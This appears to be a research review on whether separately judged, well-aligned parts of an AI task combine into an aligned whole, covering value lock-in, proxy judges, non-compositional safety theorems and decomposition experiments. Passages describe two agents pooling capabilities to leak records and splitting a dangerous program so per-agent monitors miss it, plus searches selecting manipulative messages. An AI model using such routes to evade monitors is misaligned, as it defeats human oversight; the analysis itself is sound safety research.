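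On their main measure, it did so at all three replacements they could study. Over the longer term, variety fell among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of GPT-3.5 Turbo. When the researchers followed the most active 1% of users and controlled for other influences, all six measures pointed to a loss of variety after updates, but only two results were statistically significant. Something else may have changed on the same dates, and what people type into a chatbot is only a rough guide to what they believe. Qiu and colleagues call the evidence preliminary and suggest randomised experiments, for example with a browser extension that alters a chatbot's answers.

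Tomašev and colleagues reach a different worry from a similar starting point. In one version of their model, society's norms and institutions also move towards what people currently think, at a rate κ. If outside pressures such as new technology would change them at speed v on their own, the actual speed becomes

v / (1 + (κ/w)(1 + α/λ)),

where w, α and λ again stand for how quickly people adapt, how strongly assistants pull them back and how quickly assistants learn. With κ and w both at 0.05, society changes at half the outside speed without assistants. With α and λ both at 0.1, it changes at a third of that speed, and if the assistants learn ten times more slowly, at a twelfth.

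This model suggests that assistants should learn from people faster. In Qiu and colleagues' model, however, an AI that gives more weight to people's views is more likely to push the group past the threshold. The advice differs because the models involve different dangers. In the first, circumstances keep pushing people towards suitable values and the assistant holds them back. In the second, people mistake their own views, repeated back by the AI, for evidence. A real system could have both problems, so no single update speed is safe in general.

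Carroll and colleagues warn that retraining may not undo lock-in, and this applies to the judge too. Suppose developers retrain it on Bob's feedback every month, and between two rounds he comes to believe conspiracy theories. The next month he sincerely asks for more of them, the judge learns to approve them, and he gives the same answer in every later round. Because each update accurately reflects his current wishes, the updates make the change permanent, and an outdated judge would have served the earlier Bob better.

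Discounting old feedback would make this worse. Bob's feedback from before his conversion would count for less and less, although it may be the best evidence of what he thought before the AI influenced him. Developers could keep such records separately and compare them with the latest feedback, or compare heavy users with people who hardly use the system. A gap would be a reason to look into the change before training it into the judge, but it would not prove manipulation, since people also learn useful things from AI.

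### Moral change over centuries

Months of feedback contain few large moral changes, so studying such changes requires data from a longer period. In *ProgressGym*, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) use texts from 1221 to 2022. For each of nine centuries, they trained two versions of the Llama 3 language model on that century's books, laws and other writing, to represent the people of the time. They then used a long questionnaire to summarize each model's moral views as 19 numbers.

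The researchers then set three challenges for alignment methods. The first is to keep up as the views change from one century to the next. The second is to predict how they will change. In the third, the AI's answers also influence the simulated people, as in the feedback loop, and a method scores well if these people still come close to the views that later centuries actually held.

Mai and colleagues' loop is closest to the first challenge. Qiu and colleagues argue that an AI that only follows people's present views tends to reinforce them, so keeping up isn't enough. They therefore compared methods that realign the AI to each new century with methods that extend past trends into the future.

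The results depended on the training method. With direct preference optimization, which trains a model on comparisons without a separate reward model, following people scored 31.7 on the prediction challenge, while two ways of extending the trend scored 31.3 and 30.1. With reinforcement learning from human feedback, the best way of extending the trend scored 29.5 and following scored 23.3. On the challenge with mutual influence, extending the trend scored 39.0 and following scored 36.7 with direct preference optimization, but extending the trend with reinforcement learning damaged the models so badly that the researchers could not score them. The researchers describe all these results as exploratory.

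The stand-ins are a weak point. The researchers found that their models had only a limited ability to reflect historical trends in values. Nearly all the documents are in English, and Llama 3 was trained on plenty of modern text before it was trained on any medieval writing. The scoring for the second and third challenges also gives more weight to later centuries, so later views count as better. That seems right for the abolition of slavery, but the scoring would also reward a decline in a society's morals. Still, *ProgressGym* lets researchers test an updating method on changes whose outcome they already know, which nobody can do with the values of the next ten years.

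### A change in the middle of a task

Even a legitimate change in values that reaches the judge immediately can cause problems if it comes partway through a task. Suppose a delivery company asks the system to renew its fleet and carries out each part as soon as the proxy approves it. At first, the company's owners care most about cost, so when the planner proposes a diesel fuel depot for £2 million instead of electric chargers for £3 million, the proxy approves it.

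Before the company orders its lorries, the owners become convinced that clean air matters more. Developers promptly update the proxy, which then approves electric lorries at £9 million, although diesel ones would cost £6 million.

| Plan | Cost | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Diesel depot and diesel lorries | £8 million | Deliveries run cheaply but pollute the air |
| Chargers and electric lorries | £12 million | Deliveries run and the air is cleaner |
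| Diesel depot and electric lorries | £11 million | The new lorries cannot charge, so the old diesel ones stay on the road |

The company ends up with the last plan, although anyone who cares most about cost would prefer the first and anyone who cares most about clean air would prefer the second. The proxy judged each part correctly by the values the owners held at the time, but the combined plan fails by both sets of values.

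A verifier that checks whether the lorries can refuel would catch this. But it runs only after the solution is complete, and by then the company has paid for the depot. A verifier that checks only the budget and the number of lorries would accept the plan.

One remedy is to keep the same version of the proxy until a task is finished. The company would then get a consistent diesel plan that its owners no longer want, and this problem gets worse the longer the task takes. Another remedy is to judge all the earlier parts again whenever the proxy changes. If the company hasn't built the depot yet, it can switch to the electric plan. If the depot is already built, the company can add chargers and finish with a working electric fleet for £14 million, £2 million more than if it had planned for one from the start. The owners should decide whether clean air is worth the extra money, but they wouldn't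 be asked if the proxy judged only one part at a time.

Mai and colleagues assume that the proxy applies consistent values from one part to the next, and an update in mid-task would break that assumption. Their training loop avoids this by updating the proxy only between passes through the hard tasks, so a single version judges all the parts of any one task. As a result, the planner never practises dealing with a change halfway through. Developers could add such changes to the training tasks, but the planner's reward would then have to depend on whether the old parts still fit the new ones, which the proxy's separate scores for the depot and the lorries don't measure.

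## Why aligned parts need not make an aligned whole

The delivery company got a bad plan because its owners changed their minds between one part and the next. But parts can also combine badly when nobody's values change and the judge is right about every part, as with the seven dinner tables. Mai and colleagues accept this and hope the planner will learn to avoid such combinations. How reasonable that hope is depends partly on why good parts combine badly, a question Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano debated in 2018 while discussing Christiano's plans for amplification.

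### A bureaucracy in which nobody sees the whole

Christiano described a version of amplification in which a huge number of agents each work for one day, pass messages to one another and never learn what the whole system is doing. Yudkowsky called it a Chinese Room bureaucracy, after a thought experiment by the philosopher John Searle. In the experiment, someone who knows only English sits in a room and follows instructions for handling slips of paper with Chinese writing on them. The room produces sensible replies in Chinese, although the person inside understands none of them. Yudkowsky thinks the room as a whole could understand Chinese. The person's lack of understanding would then not carry over to the whole, and Yudkowsky sees no reason to expect alignment to carry over more reliably.

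Yudkowsky argues that an agent's good intentions affect only what the agent understands. The person in the room may love dumplings but can't order them without knowing which slips are about food. He also imagines training a group of good people to carry out the steps of a computer by hand. Even if they were allowed to write a different symbol whenever they objected to what the computer was doing, the permission would be useless, because none of them could tell whether the computation served a good or evil purpose.

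As a test case, he asked whether a system of agents who start the day knowing only arithmetic, and can learn algebra by evening, could invent Hessian-free optimisation. This method trains neural networks using information about how the slope of the error changes. He chose it because no everyday comparison explains it well enough for someone to build it. He expected that the agents could manage it only by running a program that none of them understood. The outcome would then depend on the program's aims, even if the agents wanted something else.

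Christiano replied that he had never relied on the idea that a system made of aligned neurons is aligned. In his view, misalignment comes specifically from optimisation pressure, a search for whatever does best by some measure, when that measure differs from what people want. He therefore wanted to start with weak agents that do no harmful searching, combine them in ways that add ability without adding a harmful search, and repeat. He agreed that aligned agents could still carry out a harmful search between them. For instance, if they tried millions of messages and kept whichever won the most approval, they might select one that manipulates them. He said this would bring back the original problem.

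The remaining disagreement is whether small pieces of thinking, each of which somebody understands, can add up to the hardest kinds of thinking. Christiano called this the decomposability of cognitive work. He believed that people would eventually reach good enough answers even if each of them had little time. Yudkowsky wasn't sure that people of below-average intelligence who each lived for one day would ever invent the wheel. Christiano hoped to settle the matter by running experiments on simple tasks where their expectations differed.

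Yudkowsky had asked for an extra assumption under which aligned parts would make an aligned whole, and Mai and colleagues offer one, part-to-complete generalization. Their planner also sees the whole task, unlike anyone in the bureaucracy. But the planner's alignment is in doubt, and the proxy, which is supposed to be aligned, sees only one part at a time.

Christiano's reply also defends their approach less well than it defended his, because their planner learns from rewards instead of by imitating a person. This puts optimisation pressure on the step that nobody judges for alignment.

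Yudkowsky also objects that a verifier can easily test whether a program solves a Rubik's Cube, but it is much harder to test that the program does nothing else, such as using the computer's memory to transmit mobile phone signals. Christiano proposed having a smarter agent, with insight into how the weaker one works, look for such side effects. But Mai and colleagues want the overseer to be a proxy with about human ability, which would be less smart than the planner it oversees.

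### Can alignment itself be divided?

After years of looking for ways to divide the alignment problem, the researcher Stuart Armstrong has come to think that nobody can split it into simpler problems without an AI that can generalise human values. By this he means extending them sensibly to situations that nobody had in mind when describing them.

Suppose we want an AI to act on people's feedback only if they are well informed and free from coercion. Checking these two conditions separately can fail because, as Armstrong points out, we would sometimes want the AI to put people under enormous pressure. If a child is about to die and there is no time to explain, the AI should tell the parent so and demand that they act. But it should not create the emergency, or let one develop, so that it can make that demand. The warning would always fail a check for pressure, but it would pass a check for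 accuracy even if the AI had caused the danger.

Armstrong concedes that some pieces of the problem can be separated from the rest, but only very narrow ones. For example, designers can try to make an AI indifferent to whether anyone presses its off button. Such an AI would not stop anyone from pressing it, but might melt the button down to make a commemorative coin.

He discusses dividing the goal of alignment, whereas Mai and colleagues divide tasks. The obstacle is similar, though, because in both cases it may be impossible to tell whether one piece is acceptable without looking at the others. His exception also matters for their approach. A planner that can generalise human values well may combine the parts well, but then success depends mostly on that ability, and the splitting mainly supplies examples to learn from.

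### Value that belongs to no single part

None of these authors puts the problem as a formula, but a simple one can illustrate it. Suppose a plan has n parts, and part i adds vᵢ to the plan's value, meaning how strongly the people it affects would endorse it. If the parts do not affect one another, the value of the whole is

V = Σvᵢ.

A judge who makes sure that every vᵢ is positive has then made sure that V is positive too. But if pairs of parts affect one another, the formula becomes

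V = Σvᵢ + Σwᵢⱼ,

where wᵢⱼ is the value, positive or negative, that comes only from having parts i and j together. Someone who judges single parts can estimate each vᵢ but never sees any wᵢⱼ.

Medicine has many such cases. Suppose one doctor prescribes ibuprofen for a patient's sore knee and another prescribes warfarin to prevent blood clots. Each drug would help by itself, with values of 2 and 5. Together they make serious bleeding much more likely, so w is −15. Both doctors judged their own drug correctly, and their judgements add up to 7, but the value of the whole treatment is −8.

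Judging parts separately can also lead to rejecting something good. Giving someone an anaesthetic for no reason is slightly harmful (−1), and operating on someone who is awake and in pain is worse (−5). But if the patient needs the operation, doing both together might add 20, for a total of 14. A proxy that scored each part separately would give both low scores.

The number of possible interactions grows much faster than the number of parts. Ten parts form 45 pairs, while a hundred form 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three. Most of these interactions will not matter, so a judge would not need to check them all, but somebody has to know which ones do.

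Interactions can also depend on how the planner arranges the parts. Both dinner programs contained the same three parts, so they had the same vᵢ and differed only in their wᵢⱼ. As with the school places, training affects the wᵢⱼ only through R, the verifier's score. If the verifier penalises a bad interaction, training will help to remove it, as it would with lorries that cannot refuel.

The worst case is an interaction that people dislike but R rewards. Suppose the school verifier gave extra credit for a cheap bus timetable, and the buses were cheapest when the children with the hardest journeys got their places last. Training would then push the planner to place those children last, even if the proxy had scored every part perfectly. Christiano had this kind of specific pressure in mind, so his account suggests looking for trouble here first.

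People can also change their minds about a combination without changing their minds about its parts. They might still not mind an app knowing where they are or who their friends are, but come to object to it using both to work out whom they meet. In the formula, w has changed but neither v has, so even an up-to-date proxy would miss the change when scoring the two parts separately, as with the dinner guests who came to think it rude to hold spare tables.

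### Harmless abilities that enable a forbidden one

Suppose one AI agent can read a company's customer records but cannot send anything outside the company. Another can email anyone but cannot read the records. Neither can leak the records alone, but they can if they work together.

In *Safety is Non-Compositional*, Spera (2026) proves a theorem about this kind of case. In his model, each rule gives new capabilities to anyone who has all the capabilities it requires. Applying the rules to a set of capabilities A until they yield nothing new produces cl(A), the set of everything that A makes possible. A is safe if cl(A) contains nothing from a forbidden set F.

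The theorem is that two sets of capabilities can be safe separately but unsafe together. The proof needs only three capabilities, u₁, u₂ and f, and one rule, which gives f to any agent that has both u₁ and u₂. If f is forbidden, {u₁} and {u₂} are each safe because neither satisfies the rule, but {u₁, u₂} is unsafe because it leads to f. This cannot happen if every rule requires just one capability, since anything two agents can reach together is then something one of them could reach alone.

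Spera works for a company, Minerva CQ, and says a provisional patent protects the paper's methods, so he has a commercial interest in the problem. In the abstract, he describes the result as the first formal proof, to his knowledge, that safety is non-compositional. He later writes that the underlying idea is "not a new mathematical observation" and that security researchers have studied such combinations of privileges for decades. He claims only the application to AI agents as new.

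Spera also estimates how common such joint requirements are. Of 900 records of AI systems using several tools, taken from two public benchmarks, 42.6% contained a step that needed at least two earlier results at once. Most of these steps will have been harmless, and he says the figure does not show that any safety incident occurred. It does suggest that the rules behind the theorem are common in agents' work. The same team applied the same counting method to both benchmarks, and Spera has not yet completed his planned checks on two others.

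Another theorem shows that a group of individually safe agents is unsafe exactly when their joint capabilities include a minimal unsafe set, which is an unsafe set that would become safe if it lost any one capability. Spera seems to be mistaken in stating that recognising such a set is computationally hard, because one can work out what the set makes possible, then do the same with each capability removed in turn. Listing all the minimal unsafe sets can be hard because there may be an enormous number of them, but checking a particular group is quick, since it only requires pooling the group's capabilities and applying the rules.

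Checking the whole is therefore easy if somebody has written down all the rules and everything that is forbidden, but nobody can do that for human values. Alignment also differs from safety in this model, where adding a capability can never make an unsafe set safe. Adding a part can make a bad plan acceptable, so a list of bad combinations would not be enough to judge a plan. For example, a doctor who has to combine two risky drugs can add regular blood tests and a medicine that protects the stomach.

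### Why no approved list gets every pair right

A single message can have the same effect as a new capability. *Pandora's Toolbox or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (Franco and Gershenson, 2026) describes two families of simple agents. The agent αₖ sends the number k to its partner and stops. The agent βₖ runs a dangerous program if it receives k and otherwise does nothing. Each is harmless alone, because αₖ never runs anything and βₖ never receives a message. Together, αᵢ and βⱼ are dangerous exactly when i = j.

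No list of approved agents can therefore be right about every pair. α₁ and β₂ are safe together, so both would have to be on the list, and so would α₂ and β₁ for the same reason. But then α₁ and β₁ are both on the list, and together they run the dangerous program. An inspector could still avoid the danger by approving none of the β agents, but this would forbid many harmless pairs.

A programmer who read β₁'s code would immediately object to the dangerous request in it. β₁ counts as safe only because the definition is based on how an agent behaves without a partner. A better inspector would check what β₁ might do with any message it could receive.

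Franco and Gershenson also show that two agents can run a dangerous program in pieces, with one agent running the first piece and sending its output to the other. If each agent has its own monitor, both monitors will allow the requests, even if they can recognise every dangerous program perfectly. A monitor that could see both agents might detect the program. Similarly, making the proxy wiser would not help it find a fault that lies between two parts if it still saw only one of them.

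In principle, somebody could check the whole system instead. If each agent has limited memory and tools, it has a finite number of states, and a long enough simulation will show whether the system ever does anything dangerous. But if each agent has a thousand possible states, two agents have up to a million joint states and ten have up to 10³⁰. Franco and Gershenson conclude that nobody can completely verify that agents are safe, but they don't conclude that safe agents are impossible.

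Some recent papers state outright that combining aligned agents does not guarantee an aligned system. *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026) argues that the pattern of interaction between agents governs the result, even though alignment governs how each agent behaves. It reports that changing only the order in which agents spoke could change the outcome dramatically. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion from tests of agent teams.

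Such experiments do not reproduce the exact situation in the theorems. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* notes that none of the studies it cites on this question established that the individual agents were perfectly aligned before they interacted, so some of the failures may have come from misalignment in individual agents. The theorems prove that perfectly aligned parts can fail together, but not how often this happens.

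### Small errors in many parts

Even if the parts do not interact, and the whole is good whenever every part is, the proxy's occasional errors can add up over many parts. If it judges each part correctly 99% of the time, and its mistakes are independent, the chance that it judges 100 parts correctly is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. To raise that chance to 99%, it would have to judge each part correctly 99.99% of the time.

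The chance that the proxy gets all 100 parts right depends on how its mistakes are related. If they always occur together, it gets all 100 right 99% of the time. If no two ever occur together, their chances add up to 100%, so some part is always wrong. Shared mistakes were harmful in Dung and Mai's calculation, where any one of the ten safeguards could prevent failure. They are less harmful when any one mistake is enough to spoil the result.

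Developers could ask three judges about each part and go with the majority. If each is right 99% of the time and they err independently, the majority is right about 99.97% of the time, and the chance of getting all 100 parts right rises to 97%. But three copies of one proxy would tend to make the same mistakes, so the gain would be smaller.

A well-designed organisation can be more reliable than its members. *Artificial Organisations* (2026) describes a system for writing documents in which one AI writes a draft, a second checks its facts against the sources, and a third, which cannot see the sources, assesses the argument. The paper argues from 474 small projects that such a structure can produce reliable work from unreliable components. However, unlike the human-level proxy, the two reviewers in this system judge an assembled draft.

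### Majorities that contradict each other

Even if the proxy copies people's judgements perfectly, those judgements may be inconsistent when combined. *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) discusses a court of three judges that must find a defendant liable if and only if there was a valid contract (p) and the defendant breached it (q).

| | Valid contract (p) | Breach (q) | Liable (p and q) |
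|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 2 | No | Yes | No |
| Judge 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each judge is consistent, but the majority accepts that there was a contract and that the defendant breached it, and still rejects the conclusion that follows. List and Pettit call this the discursive dilemma, because a group has to choose between following its members' views on every question and holding consistent views.

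In another of their examples, three employees consider giving up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. Each would agree only if the danger is serious, the guard works and they can afford the loss. The first employee doubts that the guard works, the second that the danger is serious, and the third that they can afford the loss. Two of the three therefore accept each condition, yet all three oppose the sacrifice. A planner that asked a proxy about each condition and combined the answers would go ahead with a plan that everyone affected rejects.

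The dilemma shows that training the proxy on consistent people does not guarantee the consistency that Mai and colleagues assume. If the proxy learns the majority's view on each question separately, the views it learns can contradict each other even though each person's views are consistent.

Changing the voting rule does not generally help. List and Pettit prove that no procedure can meet all of the following demands when the questions include p, q and "p and q":

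- It works for every combination of consistent individual views.
- It gives everyone's views the same weight.
- It settles every question by the same rule, looking only at people's answers to that question.
- It always produces a complete and consistent set of answers that includes whatever follows from them.

Later work found similar limits under other conditions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief Merging and Judgment Aggregation*, Dietrich and List showed in 2007 that if a procedure need not give everyone equal weight, the only option left is dictatorship, where the group always adopts one particular person's views. This holds for a rich enough set of connected questions, if the procedure still accepts all consistent views, decides each question separately and respects unanimous answers.

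A learned proxy could be consistent by breaking one of these conditions. Developers could train it on one person's judgements, but then it would represent only that person. Or they could have it accept a claim only if a very large majority does. With k connected questions, the majority has to be larger than (k − 1)/k. Fewer than one person in k then rejects each accepted claim, so at least one person accepts them all. If that person's views are consistent, so are the accepted claims. But with 100 questions, this requires more than 99% agreement, and the proxy would accept neither side of most questions people argue about.

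Another solution is to decide the premises by majority vote and accept whatever conclusion follows. Judging only the parts of a task has much the same effect, and is how the employees would lose their pay rise. A group can also avoid the problem if it has an odd number of members and they can stand in a row so that, on every question, those who say yes are all on one side of those who say no. The majority will then always agree with the person in the middle.

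The dilemma can also look like a change in values. List and Pettit imagine a political party that votes in January to cut taxes and in June to spend more on defence, then must decide in September whether to cut other spending. A majority may oppose those cuts even if every member has held the same consistent view all year. Developers who retrained a proxy on each vote might conclude that the party had changed its mind.

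### When good parts are enough

Engineers who verify software use assume-guarantee reasoning to draw conclusions about a whole system from its parts. For each part, they state what it assumes about everything around it and what it guarantees if that assumption holds. *Compositional specification in rewriting logic* (2019) traces the method to a 1985 paper by the computer scientist Amir Pnueli. *Compositionality of Lyapunov functions via assume-guarantee reasoning* (2026) calls it a central tool in model checking, in which a program explores a system's possible behaviour to see whether the system always has a required property.

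In the notation of *Abstraction and Learning for Infinite-State Compositional Verification* (2013), ⟨A⟩ M ⟨P⟩ means that component M ensures property P whenever its surroundings satisfy assumption A. The simplest rule for two components is:

1. ⟨A⟩ M₁ ⟨P⟩: the first component ensures P if its surroundings satisfy A.
2. ⟨true⟩ M₂ ⟨A⟩: the second component satisfies A without assuming anything.
3. Therefore the two components together ensure P.

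The second step must not rely on the first component. *Verification of Asynchronous Systems with an Unspecified Component* (2017) says that the second component, M₂, has to satisfy the assumption A in all possible environments. Guarantees that depend only on each other are not enough. Two drivers who each promise to stop if the other stops can both drive on and crash without breaking a promise.

For programs that communicate with one another, *Assume, Guarantee or Repair* (2022) proves that the rule never leads to a false conclusion and that a suitable assumption exists whenever the whole system has the property. The proof of the second claim uses a complete description of M₂ as the assumption, so checking M₁ against it amounts to checking the whole system. The method saves work only when a short assumption is enough, which requires the parts to affect each other in a few ways that somebody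 can describe.

Contracts can handle the agents in *Pandora's Toolbox*. The contract for β₁ would specify that β₁ is harmless as long as it never receives the number 1. α₂ meets this condition and α₁ does not, so the contracts allow the harmless pair and reject the dangerous one. A list of approved agents could not do this, because each agent is either on the list or not.

The same kind of contract could help with the school places by letting someone who judges a single part see how it interacts with another. The proxy could approve the routine that finds a child's nearest free place on the condition that every child with a harder journey already has a place. Ranking the children by difficulty and following that order would meet the condition. A simple program could detect that alphabetical order breaks it, without understanding the rest of the plan. The routine for booking a table could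 likewise require that the guests have already agreed on a restaurant.

For this to work in Mai and colleagues' method, the proxy would have to consider how the planner might use each solution, as well as whether it looks good. People can do this for uses they foresee, but they are less likely to think of the strange uses a very capable planner might find, or to put into words the tacit knowledge Wei Dai described.

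Someone also has to say what the whole must achieve. In software, P might be that two trains never enter the same stretch of track. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) describes a contract for an AI agent that handles refunds. The agent guarantees that it will stay within its payment limit, on the assumption that another service supplies valid information about that limit. Such contracts can protect particular things that people care about, but nobody knows how to write "people would endorse this" as a property that a program can check.

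AI components are also unpredictable, because the same input can produce different outputs. For this reason, *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, calls adapting these contracts to language models an open challenge. It found no study with a general method for verifying arbitrary multi-agent systems from their parts. If each of 100 parts met its guarantee 99% of the time, and failures were independent, the chance that all of them did would again be 37%.

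Developers would have to revise the contracts along with the proxy whenever values changed. But contracts could have helped the delivery company. The contract for the diesel depot would have included the assumption that the new lorries run on diesel, so when the updated proxy approved electric lorries, a program could have reported the conflict before the company ordered them. The program would not have reported that the owners now regretted the depot itself, because the depot still met its contract.

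## Experiments in which people or weaker models check the parts

Nobody knows how to write a contract for a good summary of a novel, so only experiments can show whether combining good parts will produce one. Ought, a nonprofit, ran some of the earliest experiments with people. It used the term "factored cognition" for solving a problem by dividing it among workers who each see only a small part, much as Christiano had planned for amplification. Ought's workers first answered questions this way and later evaluated answers.

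In a 2020 experiment, Ought tested whether people could tell true claims about film reviews from false ones by checking arguments one step at a time. Ought wrote arguments of one to five steps for both kinds of claim, and each participant saw a single step without the review or the other steps. Participants exposed some of the false claims because a step looked implausible. But they often disagreed about whether a step was valid, which made the method unreliable even for arguments this short.

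### Novels summarised in pieces

In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) at OpenAI applied decomposition to a much larger task, training versions of GPT-3 to summarise novels that averaged more than 100,000 words. Having people read a whole book for each piece of feedback would have cost over 50 times as much as having them check parts of the task.

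A simple program cut each book into passages. The model summarised every passage, then summarised groups of those summaries, and continued until one summary covered the whole book. People wrote example summaries for the model to imitate and chose between pairs of its attempts. They checked each attempt only against the text the model had been given. Above the lowest level, that text was a set of earlier summaries, so a faithful summary of an incorrect one would still get a good rating.

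For each of 40 popular books published in 2020, the researchers then had two people read the book, write their own summaries and rate the model's summaries from 1 to 7. More than 5% of the best model's summaries got a 6 and more than 15% got a 5, but on average its summaries were significantly worse than the ones people wrote. Ratings for whole books were also significantly lower than for any of the smaller tasks. Wu and colleagues find this unsurprising, since the final summary contains the errors from every level.

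Some errors came from the splitting itself. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks for the heroine's hand. The rest of the chapter makes clear that he wants to dance, but the model saw only the passage and reported a marriage proposal. Wu and colleagues also worry about themes that build through small details, such as growing resentment. Each detail may be too minor to include in its chapter's summary, so the theme can be lost even if every chapter summary is good. The summaries often read like lists of events.

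One result is more encouraging for Mai and colleagues. The researchers trained a version of the model only on summarising the opening passages of each book, typically 10 to 13 of them, and on combining those summaries. It summarised whole books about as well as a version trained on every level. This is a modest case of part-to-complete generalization, because the model learned to summarise whole books from feedback on much smaller pieces.

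However, that feedback covered one combining step, unlike the proxy's scores, and summarising a set of summaries is nearly the same task at every level. The comparison also makes the smaller training set look better than it should, because training on all levels went badly, and the last model trained that way was noticeably worse than the one before it.

This experiment comes closest of the early ones to measuring alignment, because raters who had read the book said how good they found the summaries. But people mostly want the same things from a summary of a novel, so the study provides little evidence about tasks on which their values differ.

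### Splits that help people see the whole

Decomposition can also help someone understand a solution that already exists. In *Learning Task Decomposition to Assist Humans in Competitive Programming*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) asked people to repair faulty programs that GPT-4 had written for programming contests. Each program was first rewritten as smaller functions with descriptions, without changing what it did.

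The researchers wanted to learn which ways of splitting a program help people most. They scored each split by its assistive value,

η = ∫₀ᵀ eval(Aₜ) dt,

where Aₜ is the program after t minutes of repair and eval is the share of tests that it passes. Suppose two programs both start by passing 20% of the tests, and people have 40 minutes. If one split lets them fix everything after 10 minutes, it scores 0.2 × 10 + 1 × 30 = 32. If another split delays the fix until minute 30, it scores 16. GPT-4 then learned from a handful of such comparisons, and from people's comments on them, to criticise, improve and rank its own splits.

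In the study, 30 programmers spent 177 hours repairing programs. Non-experts fully repaired 30.0% of the test programs when the programs were not split into parts, and 63.3% with a learned split, slightly more than unaided experts, who repaired 56.7%. Experts repaired 90% with the learned split. The splits made little difference on easy problems.

People were bad at predicting which splits would help them. When asked to choose the more helpful of two splits without doing the repair, they were right 49.5% of the time, about the same as chance. GPT-4 was right 78.1% of the time after seeing the examples. This supports Mai and colleagues' decision to have a trained planner do the splitting, although their planner does not learn from how well people cope with its splits.

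In one example from the study, splitting a program into parts exposed a fault in how the parts fit together. The program, which was about opening and closing doors, had one function for a single door and another that applied it to all the doors. From this structure, people could tell that the program treated each door separately, although the doors in the problem affected one another. They could tell because, unlike the proxy, they saw the whole program.

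Weaker AI judges also benefited, though less impressively. GPT-3.5's accuracy at judging whether GPT-4's programs were correct rose from 6.1% to 22.4% on one set of problems.

All of these results concern the correctness of the whole program, measured with a set of tests. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that they did not try the method on subtle errors that people tend to overlook. This gap is serious because some of the same researchers later found that training on human approval can make programs harder to read without making them more correct. A planner trained in a similar way might learn to split tasks in ways that make people confident without helping them find faults.

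Decomposition can also help people say what they want before the work begins. In *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight*, Zhou, Xi and colleagues (2026) start with a vague request, such as one for a recipe-sharing website. Their system turns it into a tree of small decisions about things like features and layout. At each decision, the user picks or ranks a few options, or answers that they don't care or don't know. The system uses the answers to revise the rest of the tree, and finally writes a document describing what a programmer should build.

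The study reports a 54% improvement in alignment. To measure alignment, the researchers built a target document from an existing website and treated it as what the user really wanted. They broke the target into requirements and calculated the share that the system's document met. The table compares this share, across 37 test cases, for documents the model wrote without asking anything, after an ordinary chat, and after working through the tree.

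| Model | No questions | Ordinary chat | Tree of decisions | Gain over chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.481 | 0.503 | 0.670 | 33% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.597 | 0.565 | 0.618 | 9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.464 | 0.359 | 0.554 | 54% |

The 54% is therefore one model's relative gain, and it looks large partly because chatting made that model's documents worse. The tree improved Gemini's score by 19% compared with asking no questions.

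Most of the users were simulated by another language model, which read the target document and answered as a non-expert who wanted it. An AI judge scored the results. In a small test with one real person and ten cases, the score also rose as the person answered more questions. The researchers then had an AI build the websites, which met 65.6% of the requirements according to an AI judge, compared with 33.8% for websites built without asking any questions.

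This study measured the whole document's alignment with a stated intention. But the score is an average over separate requirements, so, like a simple sum of values, it ignores how the parts affect one another. A document could score highly even if two of its requirements together made the website unpleasant. The intention also stayed fixed, so the study did not test whether the tree would adapt if a user changed their mind.

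The researchers then trained the model that asks the questions. One version based rewards only on individual answers, and the model lost points whenever the user said they didn't care. The average score for whole documents rose from 0.527 to 0.536. Another version also rewarded the model for how much each answer improved the match with the target and for how well the whole document matched it, and the average reached 0.559.

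Training covered only two of a document's five sections. On the other three, the average was 0.500 before training. It fell to 0.487 with the reward from users' answers alone and rose to 0.518 with the combined reward. When GPT-5 wrote the documents, it rose with both rewards. These differences are small, but they suggest that feedback on small decisions improves the whole document more reliably when some of the feedback is about the whole document.

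### A million steps without a mistake

The Tower of Hanoi is an extreme test of how rare errors add up over many parts. A player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. With 20 discs, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves (2²⁰ − 1). Earlier language models that tried to write out the whole solution usually succeeded with up to five or six discs but almost always failed with more.

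Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, gave each move to a separate call of a small model, GPT-4.1 mini. Each call received the overall strategy, the previous move and the current position of the discs, and returned the next move and the new position. *LEAD* (2026), discussing the same technique, explains that discarding the earlier history prevents errors from accumulating in the model's context. But without that history, a later call would continue from a wrong position as if it were correct, so every step had to be right.

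The researchers therefore had several calls answer each step until one answer was three votes ahead of every other. If a single call is right with probability p, an answer needs a lead of k votes, and all the wrong votes go to one alternative, the chance of getting all s steps right is

(1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)⁻ˢ.

Suppose each vote has a 99.9% chance of picking the right move. Without voting, the chance of completing the million moves is practically zero. Requiring a move to lead by two votes before it is accepted raises that chance to about 35%, and requiring a lead of three raises it to 99.9%. In the actual run, the system made no mistakes.

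Voting could help only because the calls rarely made the same mistake. In two trial runs on 10,000 steps, no step went wrong both times. The researchers also discarded answers that were very long or badly formatted, because these often came from calls whose reasoning had gone wrong, and such calls were more likely to produce the same wrong move. Even so, one step took 18 rounds of voting.

Correct steps produced a correct whole here because the task had features that few others share. The researchers supplied the strategy and defined the steps in advance, so the system did not have to plan. The only information each call needed about the rest of the task was the position of the discs. Combining the parts only required carrying out the moves in order. The right answer also had to be the most likely one at every step.

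Voting lowers accuracy when the right answer is not the most likely one. If each vote has a 40% chance of being right and an answer needs a three-vote lead to win, the formula for a single step gives a 23% chance of the right result. This could happen with a proxy that has missed a change in people's values. If it usually approves plans that separate siblings, and that is now the wrong verdict, collecting more votes from it will make that verdict more likely to win. Meyerson and colleagues measured only correctness, and they could check every move because the solution was already known.

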